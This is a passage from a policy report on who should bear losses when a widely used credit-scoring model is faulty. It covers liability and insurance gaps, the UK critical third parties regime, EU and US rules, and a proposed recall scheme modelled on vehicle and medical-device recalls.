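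Existing insurance policies also leave some of these losses uncovered. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to property. Cyber insurance usually covers attacks and sometimes outages, but a faulty score is neither. A policy for professional mistakes is the closest fit, but many small firms have never needed one.

The insurance gap is widening for newer systems. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. They are unlikely to affect coverage for an ordinary credit score. American Banker (2026) cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies left significant gaps. The growth rate is a poor guide to how much insurers might have to pay, because there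 were very few such suits in 2021.

### Vendor, deployer or both

The best argument for making the vendor liable is that only the vendor can test and repair the model, and one test protects every customer. In the Workday case, Judge Lin noted that an earlier court had declined to hold individual supervisors liable because their employer would quickly correct them, but that a vendor's customers may have no such control over it.

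Vendors can object that they do not choose how customers use a score. A lender might use a score built for credit cards to price mortgages, or set an unusually high cut-off. Limiting the vendor's liability to the uses it sold the score for would answer much of this objection. The cost of liability is harder to address. In the example of the 4,000 shops, a vendor that bore the full expected loss of $600,000 would have to charge each shop $150 more a year, raising its fees by an eighth. It would also have to pay for insurance to cover a possible $12 million loss. A large vendor could manage that, but a small one might leave the market, and more firms would then share the remaining models.

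Making the deployer liable is simpler for the affected person, who usually knows which lender refused the loan and has never heard of the vendor. It also stops firms from disclaiming responsibility for decisions they hand to software. But the threat of paying for a vendor's faults would not make a small lender better at finding them. The lender might instead stop lending to people near its cut-off, where mistakes are most likely.

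The case for holding a deployer liable is much stronger for things it controls. It can record its cut-offs, keep the details of people it refused and reopen their applications once it learns of a fault. A lender that ignored the vendor's warning would have little excuse.

Under shared liability, the affected person can claim the whole loss from either the vendor or the deployer, and the two companies then divide it between them. The EU directive takes this approach for the harms it covers. But a deployer that pays the claim may struggle to recover the vendor's share. Suppose a lender refunds 100 borrowers £230 each, or £23,000 in total, for a price error that the vendor caused. If its contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of £5,000, the lender must bear the other £18,000. Shared liability would protect small deployers only if the law also stopped vendors from capping these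 repayments.

Under an exception in the EU rules, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product may agree not to recover money from that company. This makes sense when a large manufacturer buys from a start-up, but most of the lenders and shops in this report are smaller than their vendors.

Another option is to divide liability by task, so that the vendor pays for recalculating scores and for the losses its error caused, while the deployer pays for reopening decisions. That works for a faulty release like the one at Equifax, where the company can compare the wrong scores with the right ones. It works less well when a score is unsuitable for a particular group. SafeRent designed its score and landlords set the thresholds, so each could have blamed the other for a voucher holder's rejection. With shared liability, the tenant could recover the loss first, and SafeRent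 and the landlord could then argue over who was at fault.

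## What the critical third parties rules cover

Lawsuits and insurance deal with a shared error after somebody has lost money. A regulator with power over the vendor could act sooner. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created such a power in the UK, but only over suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the whole financial system. The Treasury designates these suppliers as critical third parties. The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, then oversee them jointly.

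The regime grew out of concern about cloud computing. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the industry's reliance on shared suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that this reliance could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw the suppliers more directly. The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it.

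### How the Treasury chooses suppliers

The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and the number and type of firms that use them.

1. The regulators recommend a supplier.
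2. The Treasury consults the regulators and invites the supplier to respond, usually within three months.
3. The Treasury decides, generally within another three months.
4. If it designates the supplier, it publishes regulations, which Parliament neither debates nor approves.

Bringing a vendor into the regime takes about six months, so the Treasury could not do it in time to deal with a scoring fault that lasts three weeks.

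According to the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), the regulators also consider whether customers could switch to another supplier. They do not usually recommend a company if they already supervise the resilience of the same services. This could keep out UK credit bureaus, which need FCA authorisation, but only if their existing supervision covers resilience.

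The Treasury had designated nine companies by 17 November 2026.

| Legal entity | Main service to financial firms | Round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
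| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Investment management software | November 2026 |
| Bloomberg L.P. | Market data | November 2026 |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payments software | November 2026 |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Software for processing trades | November 2026 |
| Form3 UK Limited | Payment processing | November 2026 |

The July designations took effect on the 13th, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) names the firms designated in November. None of the nine designated firms is a credit bureau, and the Treasury described the July group as cloud providers, not as suppliers of AI models.

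In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she was "perplexed" by the Treasury's apparent inertia (Computer Weekly).

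The committee had also accused the regulators of waiting to see what AI would do. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. By November the Treasury had designated large cloud providers, as the committee wanted, but had not designated any company for its AI models.

That could change without a new law. According to the Treasury Committee's letter to AI companies, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the Bank and the FCA both told the committee that the Treasury could bring some AI providers into the regime. The July announcement named the four cloud companies but did not list the services, so it is also unclear from the announcement whether the regime already covers any AI models they host.

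### What a designated supplier must do

The regulators set out their expectations in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024). Six fundamental rules require a supplier to:

1. conduct its business with integrity;
2. use due skill, care and diligence;
3. act prudently;
4. have effective strategies and systems for managing risk;
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly;
6. be open with the regulators and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

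The first five rules apply only to systemic services, meaning those whose disruption could threaten the financial system. The sixth applies to everything the supplier provides to financial firms. If a designated company also sold a minor credit score, it might have to tell the regulators about a serious fault in the score, but the detailed rules on testing and repair would not cover the score.

Those detailed rules cover eight areas, including supply chains, cyber security, changes to a service, incidents and the orderly end of a service. The supplier must send the regulators an assessment of its own compliance within three months of designation and then every year. Within twelve months of designation, it must also map the people, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service, write an incident playbook and run its first scenario tests. For the four cloud companies, the three-month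 and twelve-month deadlines were 13 October 2026 and 13 July 2027.

In a scenario test, the supplier assumes that something has gone badly wrong and checks whether it can keep the service within the "maximum tolerable level of disruption" it has set. The regulators expect these tests to include failures such as a ransomware attack, a power cut or a botched update. Their list does not include a model that keeps running but returns wrong answers, though a supplier could add that scenario.

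### A three-week scoring fault under the rules

Suppose the Treasury has designated a credit bureau and treats its scores as a systemic service. A change to the bureau's code then makes some scores wrong for three weeks, as happened at Equifax.

The rule on changes would be the most useful. Before altering a systemic service, the supplier must assess, record, test, verify and approve the change. It should also plan what to do if the change fails, which may include a rollback, and monitor the service afterwards. Testing the change by comparing old and new scores for a few dozen people could have caught the Equifax fault before any lender received a wrong score. The record of changes would also give the exact dates needed for a look-back.

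If the fault got through, the supplier would have to decide whether it was an incident. The definition is broad, since disruption includes a service "not performing as intended" in whole or in part. But the supplier has to report an incident only if the disruption is serious. The clearest sign of a serious disruption is that it exceeds the supplier's own maximum tolerable level of disruption, which must include at least one measure of time, and other measures only where appropriate.

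A bureau that chose "no more than four hours without service" could send out wrong scores for three weeks without breaking its limit. The Equifax server would have broken a second limit of 1% wrong scores at once, because about 12% of its mortgage scores were wrong. The regulators could press a supplier to adopt a limit like that. The supplier should also consider whether a fault needs urgent attention from senior managers, so a responsible bureau might report it even if it had chosen its limit poorly.

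A supplier that recognises a serious incident must send an initial report as soon as practicable, further reports when the situation changes significantly, and a final report with the root causes and planned remedies. The regulators normally expect the final report within 30 working days of the end of the incident. Equifax finished its fix on 8 April 2022, so under the UK rules its final report would have been due around 25 May. By one account, Equifax first notified lenders only a few days before that date. Under the UK rules, they would have received an initial report weeks earlier, while some of the affected loans were still open.

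The reports would not reach everyone who needed them.

| Who | What they would receive |
| --- | --- |
| The three regulators | All the reports, with the names of the affected financial firms |
| A financial firm that buys the score directly | All the reports, without the information meant only for regulators |
| A lender that buys it through a reseller | Possibly nothing, because the supplier may not know the lender uses it |
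| A landlord or shop outside financial regulation | Nothing under the reporting rules |
| A refused applicant | Nothing under the reporting rules |

A supplier may include customers outside finance in its incident playbook, but it doesn't have to. Its duty to report starts only when it knows something is wrong. The rules require monitoring after a change, but otherwise they would do little to help a bureau notice gradual drift.

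### Whether regulators could order a repair or a look-back

The Act lets the regulators direct a designated supplier in writing to do or stop doing anything. They could therefore order the bureau to roll back its software or stop selling the faulty score. They can also demand information, investigate, and discipline or publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules. When deciding whether to act against a supplier, they consider how quickly and effectively it fixed the problem, which gives it some reason to act quickly.

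The regulators could probably use this power to make the bureau recalculate three weeks of scores and send the corrected scores to lenders. But the regime exists to protect the financial system, so they would have to explain why leaving past scores wrong threatened it. That would be harder to justify than stopping a fault that is still spreading.

This power applies only to suppliers, so the regulators could not use it to make lenders reopen their decisions. The FCA regulates most consumer lenders separately and can order an industry-wide compensation scheme, but it generally needs evidence that firms broke its rules. A lender that used a faulty score in good faith may not have broken any.

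A more basic difficulty is that the Treasury might never designate the bureau, because wrong refusals do little damage to lenders. In the earlier example of 1,000 lenders, a fault caused 2,400 wrong refusals a month. At £3,000 a loan, lenders would lend £7.2 million less a month, or £7,200 each, which would not cause any of them to fail.

A fault would be more likely to meet the test if it raised scores for months, so that many lenders made bad loans, or if it became so notorious that people stopped trusting lenders' decisions. The regulators' guidance mentions several firms relying on one supplier's AI model, but the risks it describes are that the firms might all buy or sell at the same time or that a drifting model might destabilise the system. Those risks are very different from a person being wrongly refused a car loan.

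### What stays with the small lender

Firms that use a designated supplier remain responsible for checking it, managing the risks and planning for failures, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The checks should be proportionate, so a fifteen-person lender does not have to investigate Amazon as thoroughly as a large bank would.

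The rules do give that lender some help. A designated supplier must tell customers its maximum tolerable level of disruption and give them enough timely information to manage their risks. It should also share its plans for ending the service, so that customers can prepare their own. After an incident, its final report should include any general advice that would help affected firms, such as which software patch to install. Few small lenders could negotiate all this on their own.

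But the supplier that owes them this help often doesn't calculate the score. For example, a scoring vendor might run its model on a designated company's cloud. The cloud company has to report an outage to the financial firms it supplies, but it has nothing to report if the vendor's code is wrong, because the cloud is still working. This arrangement is realistic, because Amazon counts loan assessments among the main uses of AI it sees (FIN's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*).

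The lender would therefore have to rely on its contract with the vendor. Its contingency plan should cover wrong scores as well as missing ones, which could mean having a second score for comparison or someone on staff who can review cases near the cut-off.

Regulators may learn more about these arrangements from the firms. On 18 March 2026 the FCA published final rules on how firms report operational incidents and their important suppliers. About 90% of the firms that only the FCA regulates will have a lighter form of incident reporting, according to the summary *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*. If many lenders named the same vendor in their incident reports, the FCA could connect cases that each lender had thought were isolated. But a small lender can't report an error it misses, and it would usually miss a wrong score unless the vendor told it.

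### The EU and the United States

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also lets supervisors designate critical technology suppliers and inspect them. The FCA notes that the same company may come under both regimes. The UK regulators have signed a memorandum to coordinate their oversight with the authorities that run other regimes.

UK regulators can order a supplier to make a repair, but overseers under the EU's DORA can only recommend one. The supplier then has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal. National regulators can then put pressure on the supplier's customers and, as a last resort, make them stop using the service. That could harm a customer with no alternative supplier more than it harms the supplier.

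DORA requires a financial firm to tell its clients without undue delay when a major technology incident affects their financial interests, which would be useful after a scoring fault. The UK rules for critical third parties include no such duty to the public. The DORA duty might not help a refused applicant, who may never have become a client. A firm could also argue that a wrong score from a working server falls outside DORA's definition of an incident, which centres on the security of computer systems.

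The closest US law is the Bank Service Company Act, which the Bank of England describes as a similar regime. It lets federal bank regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The company doesn't have to be designated first. The services include statistical work, which could plausibly cover calculating a credit score, so the Act may apply to much smaller vendors than the UK regime would.

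However, the examinations cover only a vendor's work for banks. A vendor such as Fiserv serves both banks and credit unions, so an examiner could miss a weakness in a product that only credit unions buy. The Act also gives examiners no authority over a score that the vendor sells to a landlord.

US suppliers must also notify banks of some computer-security incidents, but an accidental coding fault may not count as one. The CFPB could still act against Equifax because its order rested on consumer law, which did not require the agency to show any danger to the banking system.

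### Whether regulators should oversee accuracy

Extending these regimes to the accuracy of shared models would spare small firms much duplicated work. If 4,000 firms each spent two days a year checking the same vendor, they would spend 8,000 days in total, about as many as 36 people work in a year. Most would learn little, because the vendor would not let them inspect its code. A team of ten regulators with legal powers could learn far more using about a quarter of the staff time. Larger firms struggle too. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England official, told MPs that managers' understanding of AI models was a concern, perhaps especially for models from third parties (UK Parliament).

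The existing UK rules already partly address errors in shared models. In its 2024 AI update, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the FCA wrote that the regime was broad enough to address the "systemic use of a common AI model", including biased data and weak models. The regulators could ask a designated supplier for a limit on wrong scores, alongside the limit on downtime, without a change in the law.

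Cost is a serious objection to oversight, especially for small vendors. Suppose compliance costs a vendor £1 million a year. A vendor with 4,000 customers could recover that by charging each £250, but one with 200 customers would have to charge £5,000, and most would probably leave for the larger vendor. Oversight, like liability, could therefore lead more firms to share one model. The industry group UK Finance (2024) supports the regime but warns that detailed, prescriptive requirements could stifle innovation.

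The regime is also designed to cover few companies. The Treasury expects critical third parties to remain a small share of all suppliers, and the regulators have organised their oversight around that. To cover every widely used credit, fraud and tenant-screening model, the regulators would need many more staff, including people who can test models. The law would also need a different test for which companies to cover, since few vendors of these models could threaten financial stability.

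Accuracy is also harder to supervise than availability. Anyone can agree that a server is down, but there was no agreed answer to how far Upstart's model should tighten lending in a weak economy. A regulator that ruled on such a question would in effect be setting lenders' credit policy, and if it imposed the same answer on every vendor, their models would become more alike.

Regulators also worry about seeming to vouch for a supplier. A designated company must not suggest that the regulators have approved or endorsed it, and the FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation. This rule can work while regulators look at backup sites and incident plans, but it would be much harder to keep to if they tested a score's accuracy every year. A small lender could reasonably take the absence of public criticism as a sign that the score was sound, and check it less carefully. The vendor would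 gain customers, and any fault the regulators missed would affect more lenders.

A narrower extension would avoid most of these problems. The regulators would let the vendor judge how accurate its model should be, but would require it to control changes, report any fault it found and tell every customer about it, including those outside finance. Designated suppliers already have these duties, except the duty to tell customers outside finance. The duties would cost less than regular accuracy tests and would not suggest that a regulator had approved the score. But Parliament would still have to change the Act, because the Treasury cannot designate a vendor merely for harming the people it scores.

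## How a recall of a widely used model could work

UK regulators can order a designated vendor to repair a fault, but their rules do not require the vendor to trace every firm that used the faulty version or to report how many past decisions those firms corrected. A recall would require both. The United States has long-established recall systems for cars and medical devices, and both now deal with AI software.

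### Vehicle recalls

Either a manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can decide that a vehicle has a safety defect. The manufacturer then has four main duties, according to NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) and its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

1. Report the defect to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that it affects safety.
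2. Write to owners within 60 days of that report. If no repair is ready, the manufacturer sends an interim letter and writes again when it is.
3. Remedy the defect free of charge.
4. Tell NHTSA how many vehicles it has repaired, every quarter for two years and then once a year for three.

Car makers buy parts from common suppliers, so the rules also cover something close to a shared error. If several makers have installed the same defective part, the supplier must report the part and each maker must report its own vehicles. The supplier must also give NHTSA the name, address and phone number of every manufacturer that bought the part.

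The recalls of Takata airbags strained this system because most of the major car makers had used the airbags and there were not enough replacements. NHTSA scheduled repairs by risk, which depended partly on a vehicle's age and exposure to heat and humidity. Mercedes-Benz repaired only 12.2% of the vehicles in its Takata recalls, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. Part of the gap reflects the age of the Takata cars, because owners of older cars are less likely to return to a dealer. In a model recall, the vendor could supply corrected software to every customer, but the customers might not have enough staff to reopen old decisions.

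NHTSA measures progress with a completion rate:

vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach)

For recalls that the major makers began between 2018 and 2022, the average completion rate after five quarters was 62.1%. Rates were roughly 80% when the repair was available within 60 days of the report to NHTSA, and roughly 50% when owners had to wait a year. The makers supply these figures, and NHTSA cannot verify them. In NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, rates for individual recalls after eight quarters range from 0% to 100%.

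The five-day deadline starts with the manufacturer's own decision, so a slow decision delays the deadline. NHTSA can force a recall, but it must investigate first. Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) describes a sample of investigations from 2018 and 2019 in which the preliminary stage took 617 days on average, against a target of 120 days.

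The deadline for telling owners would also be too late for credit. Equifax finished its fix on 8 April 2022. If it had reported the fault under these rules five working days after that, it could have waited until 14 June to tell lenders, which is later than it actually told them.

### Waymo's software recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis in US cities. It owns all the vehicles and updates their software itself, much as a vendor updates a hosted model. In the past year it has filed five recalls, each covering all or most of its driverless fleet.

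| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Fix at the time of filing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on too early | 3,067 | Already installed |
| May 2026 | Cars could drive into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 | None; Waymo restricted driving in bad weather |
| June 2026 | Cars entered construction zones on freeways | 3,871 | None; installed later that month |
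| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None; Waymo stopped freeway trips |
| November 2026 | Cars could respond wrongly to officers directing traffic | 4,488 | Already installed |

Two of the recalls came after Waymo had fixed the fault. For the fault involving officers directing traffic, Waymo completed the update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). So a manufacturer has to file a recall even if it has already repaired the defect, a duty Equifax did not have.

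A manufacturer can also file a recall report before it has a fix. When Waymo reported the flooding problem in May, it had already limited where and when its cars could drive. NHTSA accepted the report but required an amended one describing the final remedy (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem at the end of November. In the meantime, Waymo had removed freeway trips from its service nationwide.

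The school bus recall involved a feature, useful elsewhere, that was designed to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars stopped for a school bus, judged that they were in its way and drove past it while its stop arm was still out. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

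By NHTSA's formula, that recall was 100% complete within two weeks. But a year later, the agency opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The construction-zone problem also seems to have returned. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), every affected vehicle had the new software by 29 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents. A completion rate measures only how many users received the remedy, so someone still has to check that it works.

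### Medical device recalls

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products in the United States, sorts recalls by severity, which NHTSA does not.

| Class | Likely harm |
| --- | --- |
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm |
| III | Harm unlikely |

The company usually starts the recall, which can be a software correction, and the FDA assigns its class. The FDA's recall guidelines also provide for effectiveness checks, in which someone contacts customers to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the risk, the checks cover all customers, a share as small as 2%, or none.

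Makers of AI-enabled devices can also agree on future updates with the FDA in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for a credit score would put in writing what each update should do. If the plan allowed no score to move by more than ten points and a release moved some by 25, the vendor could not easily argue that the change was intentional.

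*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2025, examined 950 devices and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one problem could appear several times. Of the 182 recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, the closest medical equivalent of a wrong score. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the FDA's most common route. Companies had not resolved 108 of the recalls by the end of the study, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

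*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a published study of clinical performance. Recall counts include only faults that somebody found, so low recall rates do not prove that the other devices were sound.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the nearest equivalent to a recall law for models. It places most duties on a system's provider, normally the vendor, and the strictest ones apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so the vendor of a shop's fraud tool would owe none of the high-risk duties. A simple points table may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

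The EU AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, and recalling it means getting it back from deployers or putting it out of use. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, so three weeks of wrong credit scores would probably count as a breach.

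A deployer, such as a lender, that has reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and inform the vendor and the national authority. The authority can then order the system to be corrected, withdrawn or recalled within at most 15 working days. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the Equifax scores, but not for the duplicate debts, some of which had been in Equifax's files for more than two years before it found them.

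The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine one that fails to comply. However, a lender that turns a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring tool can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, and a lender with fifteen staff could hardly carry out all the duties that follow.

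The Act would make the vendor repair the model and warn its customers, but it does not make lenders reopen past decisions, require anyone to report a completion rate, or make the vendor pay for the work. A refused applicant can ask the lender to explain the system's role in the decision, but nobody has to tell the applicant that the score was wrong. The EU's public database will list high-risk systems, but only public bodies have to register as deployers, so it can't be used to find the lenders.

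### Published proposals

Most published proposals for withdrawing AI models concern the most capable general models and the risk of disaster. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams proposed that developers prepare a range of responses in advance, from restricting particular users or uses to shutting a model down. They recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, have a dedicated team and make sure customer agreements allow such measures. Developers could easily apply these measures to a hosted credit score. The proposal does not cover freely downloadable models, because they considered the restrictions largely unenforceable there.

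In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully. The requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control, and developers would have had to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further with individual companies. In 2023 it took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid had bought the technology from outside vendors, but the settlement required nothing of other shops with the same software.

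These proposals and orders focus on stopping the use of a model. None includes a way to find everyone harmed by a faulty credit score, which is the harder part of a recall.

### A recall for 3,000 lenders

Suppose a vendor sells a credit score to 3,000 lenders, 2,400 of them directly and 600 through 20 resellers. On 1 March it releases version 4.2, which takes 25 points off every score. The vendor discovers the fault on 21 March and rolls back to version 4.1 the same day.

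Each lender receives 40 applications a month and declines anyone who scores below 640. With the same spread of scores as before, the fault raises the refusal rate from 20% to 30%. Over three weeks, the lenders receive 84,000 applications and wrongly refuse about 8,400 people, nearly three per lender, and the recall has to reach these people.

#### The register

The vendor first needs to know who used version 4.2, and when. Its server logs show this for direct customers, but a reseller's customers may appear as a single account. If the vendor told only its direct customers, it would miss the lenders that wrongly refused 1,680 of the 8,400 people. A rule like NHTSA's for shared parts would make the vendor name its resellers and each reseller notify its own customers. The companies may object that their customer lists are commercial secrets, but a regulator could hold the lists and use them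 only in a recall.

A register works much less well for downloaded weights, which the developer cannot call back. The developer could still ask for a contact address at each download, post a warning on the download page and publish the file's digital fingerprint so that firms can check whether they have the faulty file. Resellers that build the file into a product could have the same duty as other resellers. These steps would miss many copies, but car recalls are worth running even though more than a third of the vehicles go unrepaired.

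#### The trigger

A recall system needs a rule for when a fault requires a recall. If the vendor decides, as in car recalls, it can delay. A numerical trigger leaves less room for that. For example, the law could require a recall whenever more than 1 score in 1,000 differs by ten points or more from the score the vendor's documented method should produce. Version 4.2 would meet that test on its first day, because every score is wrong by 25 points.

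Comparing a model's scores with its documented method also helps when deployers disagree about what counts as a fault, as lenders could have disagreed over Upstart's model. If the model does what its documents describe, the vendor should announce the change and let each lender choose which version to use. But no lender is entitled to keep using a model that breaks the law, for example by discriminating on race.

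Vendors may also hide a fault that nobody else has noticed. Suppose a recall would cost this vendor £400,000, and a hidden fault has a 20% chance of being exposed, which would force the vendor to run the recall anyway. Hiding the fault then saves money on average unless the penalty is more than £1.6 million, which exceeds the vendor's yearly income of £1.44 million at £1 a score. If the chance of exposure rose to 50%, a penalty of more than £400,000 would be enough. Better detection may therefore do more than heavy fines, for instance if lenders complained to a regulator that could sort the complaints by vendor.

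#### The severity class

Small firms would soon learn to ignore recall notices if every trivial fault triggered one. Recalls could be divided by severity into the three classes below, adapted from the FDA's.

| Class | Effect of the fault | Deadline to tell deployers | Past decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Could reverse more than 1% of decisions, or discriminates unlawfully | Next working day | Deployers reopen all affected refusals and refund wrong prices |
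| 2 | Could reverse some decisions, but no more than 1% | Five working days | The same, with a longer deadline |
| 3 | Changes scores but hardly any decisions | Next release notes | Only if a deployer or applicant asks |

The vendor doesn't know the lenders' cut-offs, but it can test a range of common ones. In this case, the fault would reverse about 6% of decisions at a cut-off of 600 and about 12% at 700, so it is in class 1 whichever cut-off the lenders use. A regulator could overrule a vendor that put a fault in too mild a class.

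Even a class 1 recall should not automatically shut the model down, because withdrawing it everywhere would itself cause a failure at every firm at once. Suppose the vendor had no sound version to go back to. The 3,000 lenders together receive about 4,000 applications a day, and the fault makes them wrongly refuse 400 of those. If the vendor switched the score off and the lenders' software declined everyone without a score, the lenders would wrongly refuse 3,200 people a day, eight times as many.

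The vendor should restrict the model's use, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways, rather than shut the model down. It could tell lenders to have staff review applicants just below the cut-off. A full shutdown would be reasonable only for lenders that can assess every application by hand and that first turn off the automatic refusals.

#### The notice

NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022) lists what a letter to car owners must contain, and most of the items also apply to a model. The adapted letter below is short enough for a lender with no technical staff.

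| Letter to a car owner | Notice to a lender |
| --- | --- |
| Which vehicle | Score version 4.2, which you used from 1 to 21 March |
| What is wrong | Every score was 25 points too low |
| Precautions until the repair | Do not use any stored score from those dates |
| The free remedy and its date | Corrected scores for your 28 applicants are attached |
| What the owner should do | Compare each corrected score with the cut-off you used that day, and write to anyone who should have passed |
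| Where to complain | The regulator's address, if the vendor does not help you |

The vendor should send the notice without waiting to recalculate every score. It can send a warning the next working day and the corrected scores a week or two later, as car makers send an interim letter and then a final one. Speed matters more than in car recalls, because refused applicants soon borrow elsewhere or give up.

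#### The money

The vendor should also pay lenders for the staff time spent on the review, which Equifax's reimbursement offer did not cover. Once it has the corrected scores, a lender could check 28 applications and write three letters in about two hours. A fixed payment of £100 for each completed review would cover that time. For 3,000 lenders, these payments would total £300,000. The remaining £100,000 of the vendor's costs would go on recalculating scores, sending notices and reporting progress. Compensation for applicants' losses would be extra.

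A vendor that has to pay £400,000 out of an income of £1.44 million might go bankrupt in the middle of a recall. Regulators could require the vendor to hold a reserve or buy a guarantee for the lenders' payments. If such a fault happened once in twenty years, the expected cost would be £15,000 a year, or £5 for each lender, plus the cost of keeping the money available.

#### The look-back duty

Car owners do not have to take recalled cars in for repair. That is tolerable because owners who ignore a recall letter put themselves at risk, though they also endanger other road users. A lender that ignores a model recall notice risks nothing, while the harm falls on an applicant who never received the notice. A model recall therefore has to bind the deployer as well as the vendor, for example by requiring the deployer to finish its look-back within 90 days.

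The lender only has to offer a new assessment, and the vendor pays for the time it takes, which weakens the objection that the duty punishes lenders for a fault they didn't cause. The duty is harder to enforce on landlords and shops, which often have no regulator that routinely checks them, so a consumer protection authority would have to act on complaints.

#### The completion rate

Suppose the resellers pass the notice to 500 of their 600 customers, so 2,900 lenders receive it, and 2,500 of those complete the review. Those 2,500 lenders can't find 10% of the people they wrongly refused, because they have deleted the contact details or lost their records of the cut-off.

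| What happened | People |
| --- | --- |
| The lender never received the notice | 280 |
| The lender received it and did nothing | 1,120 |
| The lender reviewed its decisions but lacked the records | 700 |
| The lender offered a new assessment | 6,300 |
| Total wrongly refused | 8,400 |

The vendor could truthfully report several completion rates. It replaced the faulty version on all of its own servers, and 86% of the lenders it notified and 83% of all lenders completed the review. But only 75% of the people the fault harmed received an offer. If the vendor could deduct everyone who couldn't be reached, as car makers deduct stolen and scrapped vehicles, it would exclude the 280 and the 700 and report 85%. That would give lenders and vendors less reason to keep good records, so a model recall should count people, including those who can't be reached because records are missing.

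Even an offer doesn't undo the original refusal. If half of the 6,300 people replied, the lenders would reassess 3,150, some of whom would no longer qualify or would need less money.

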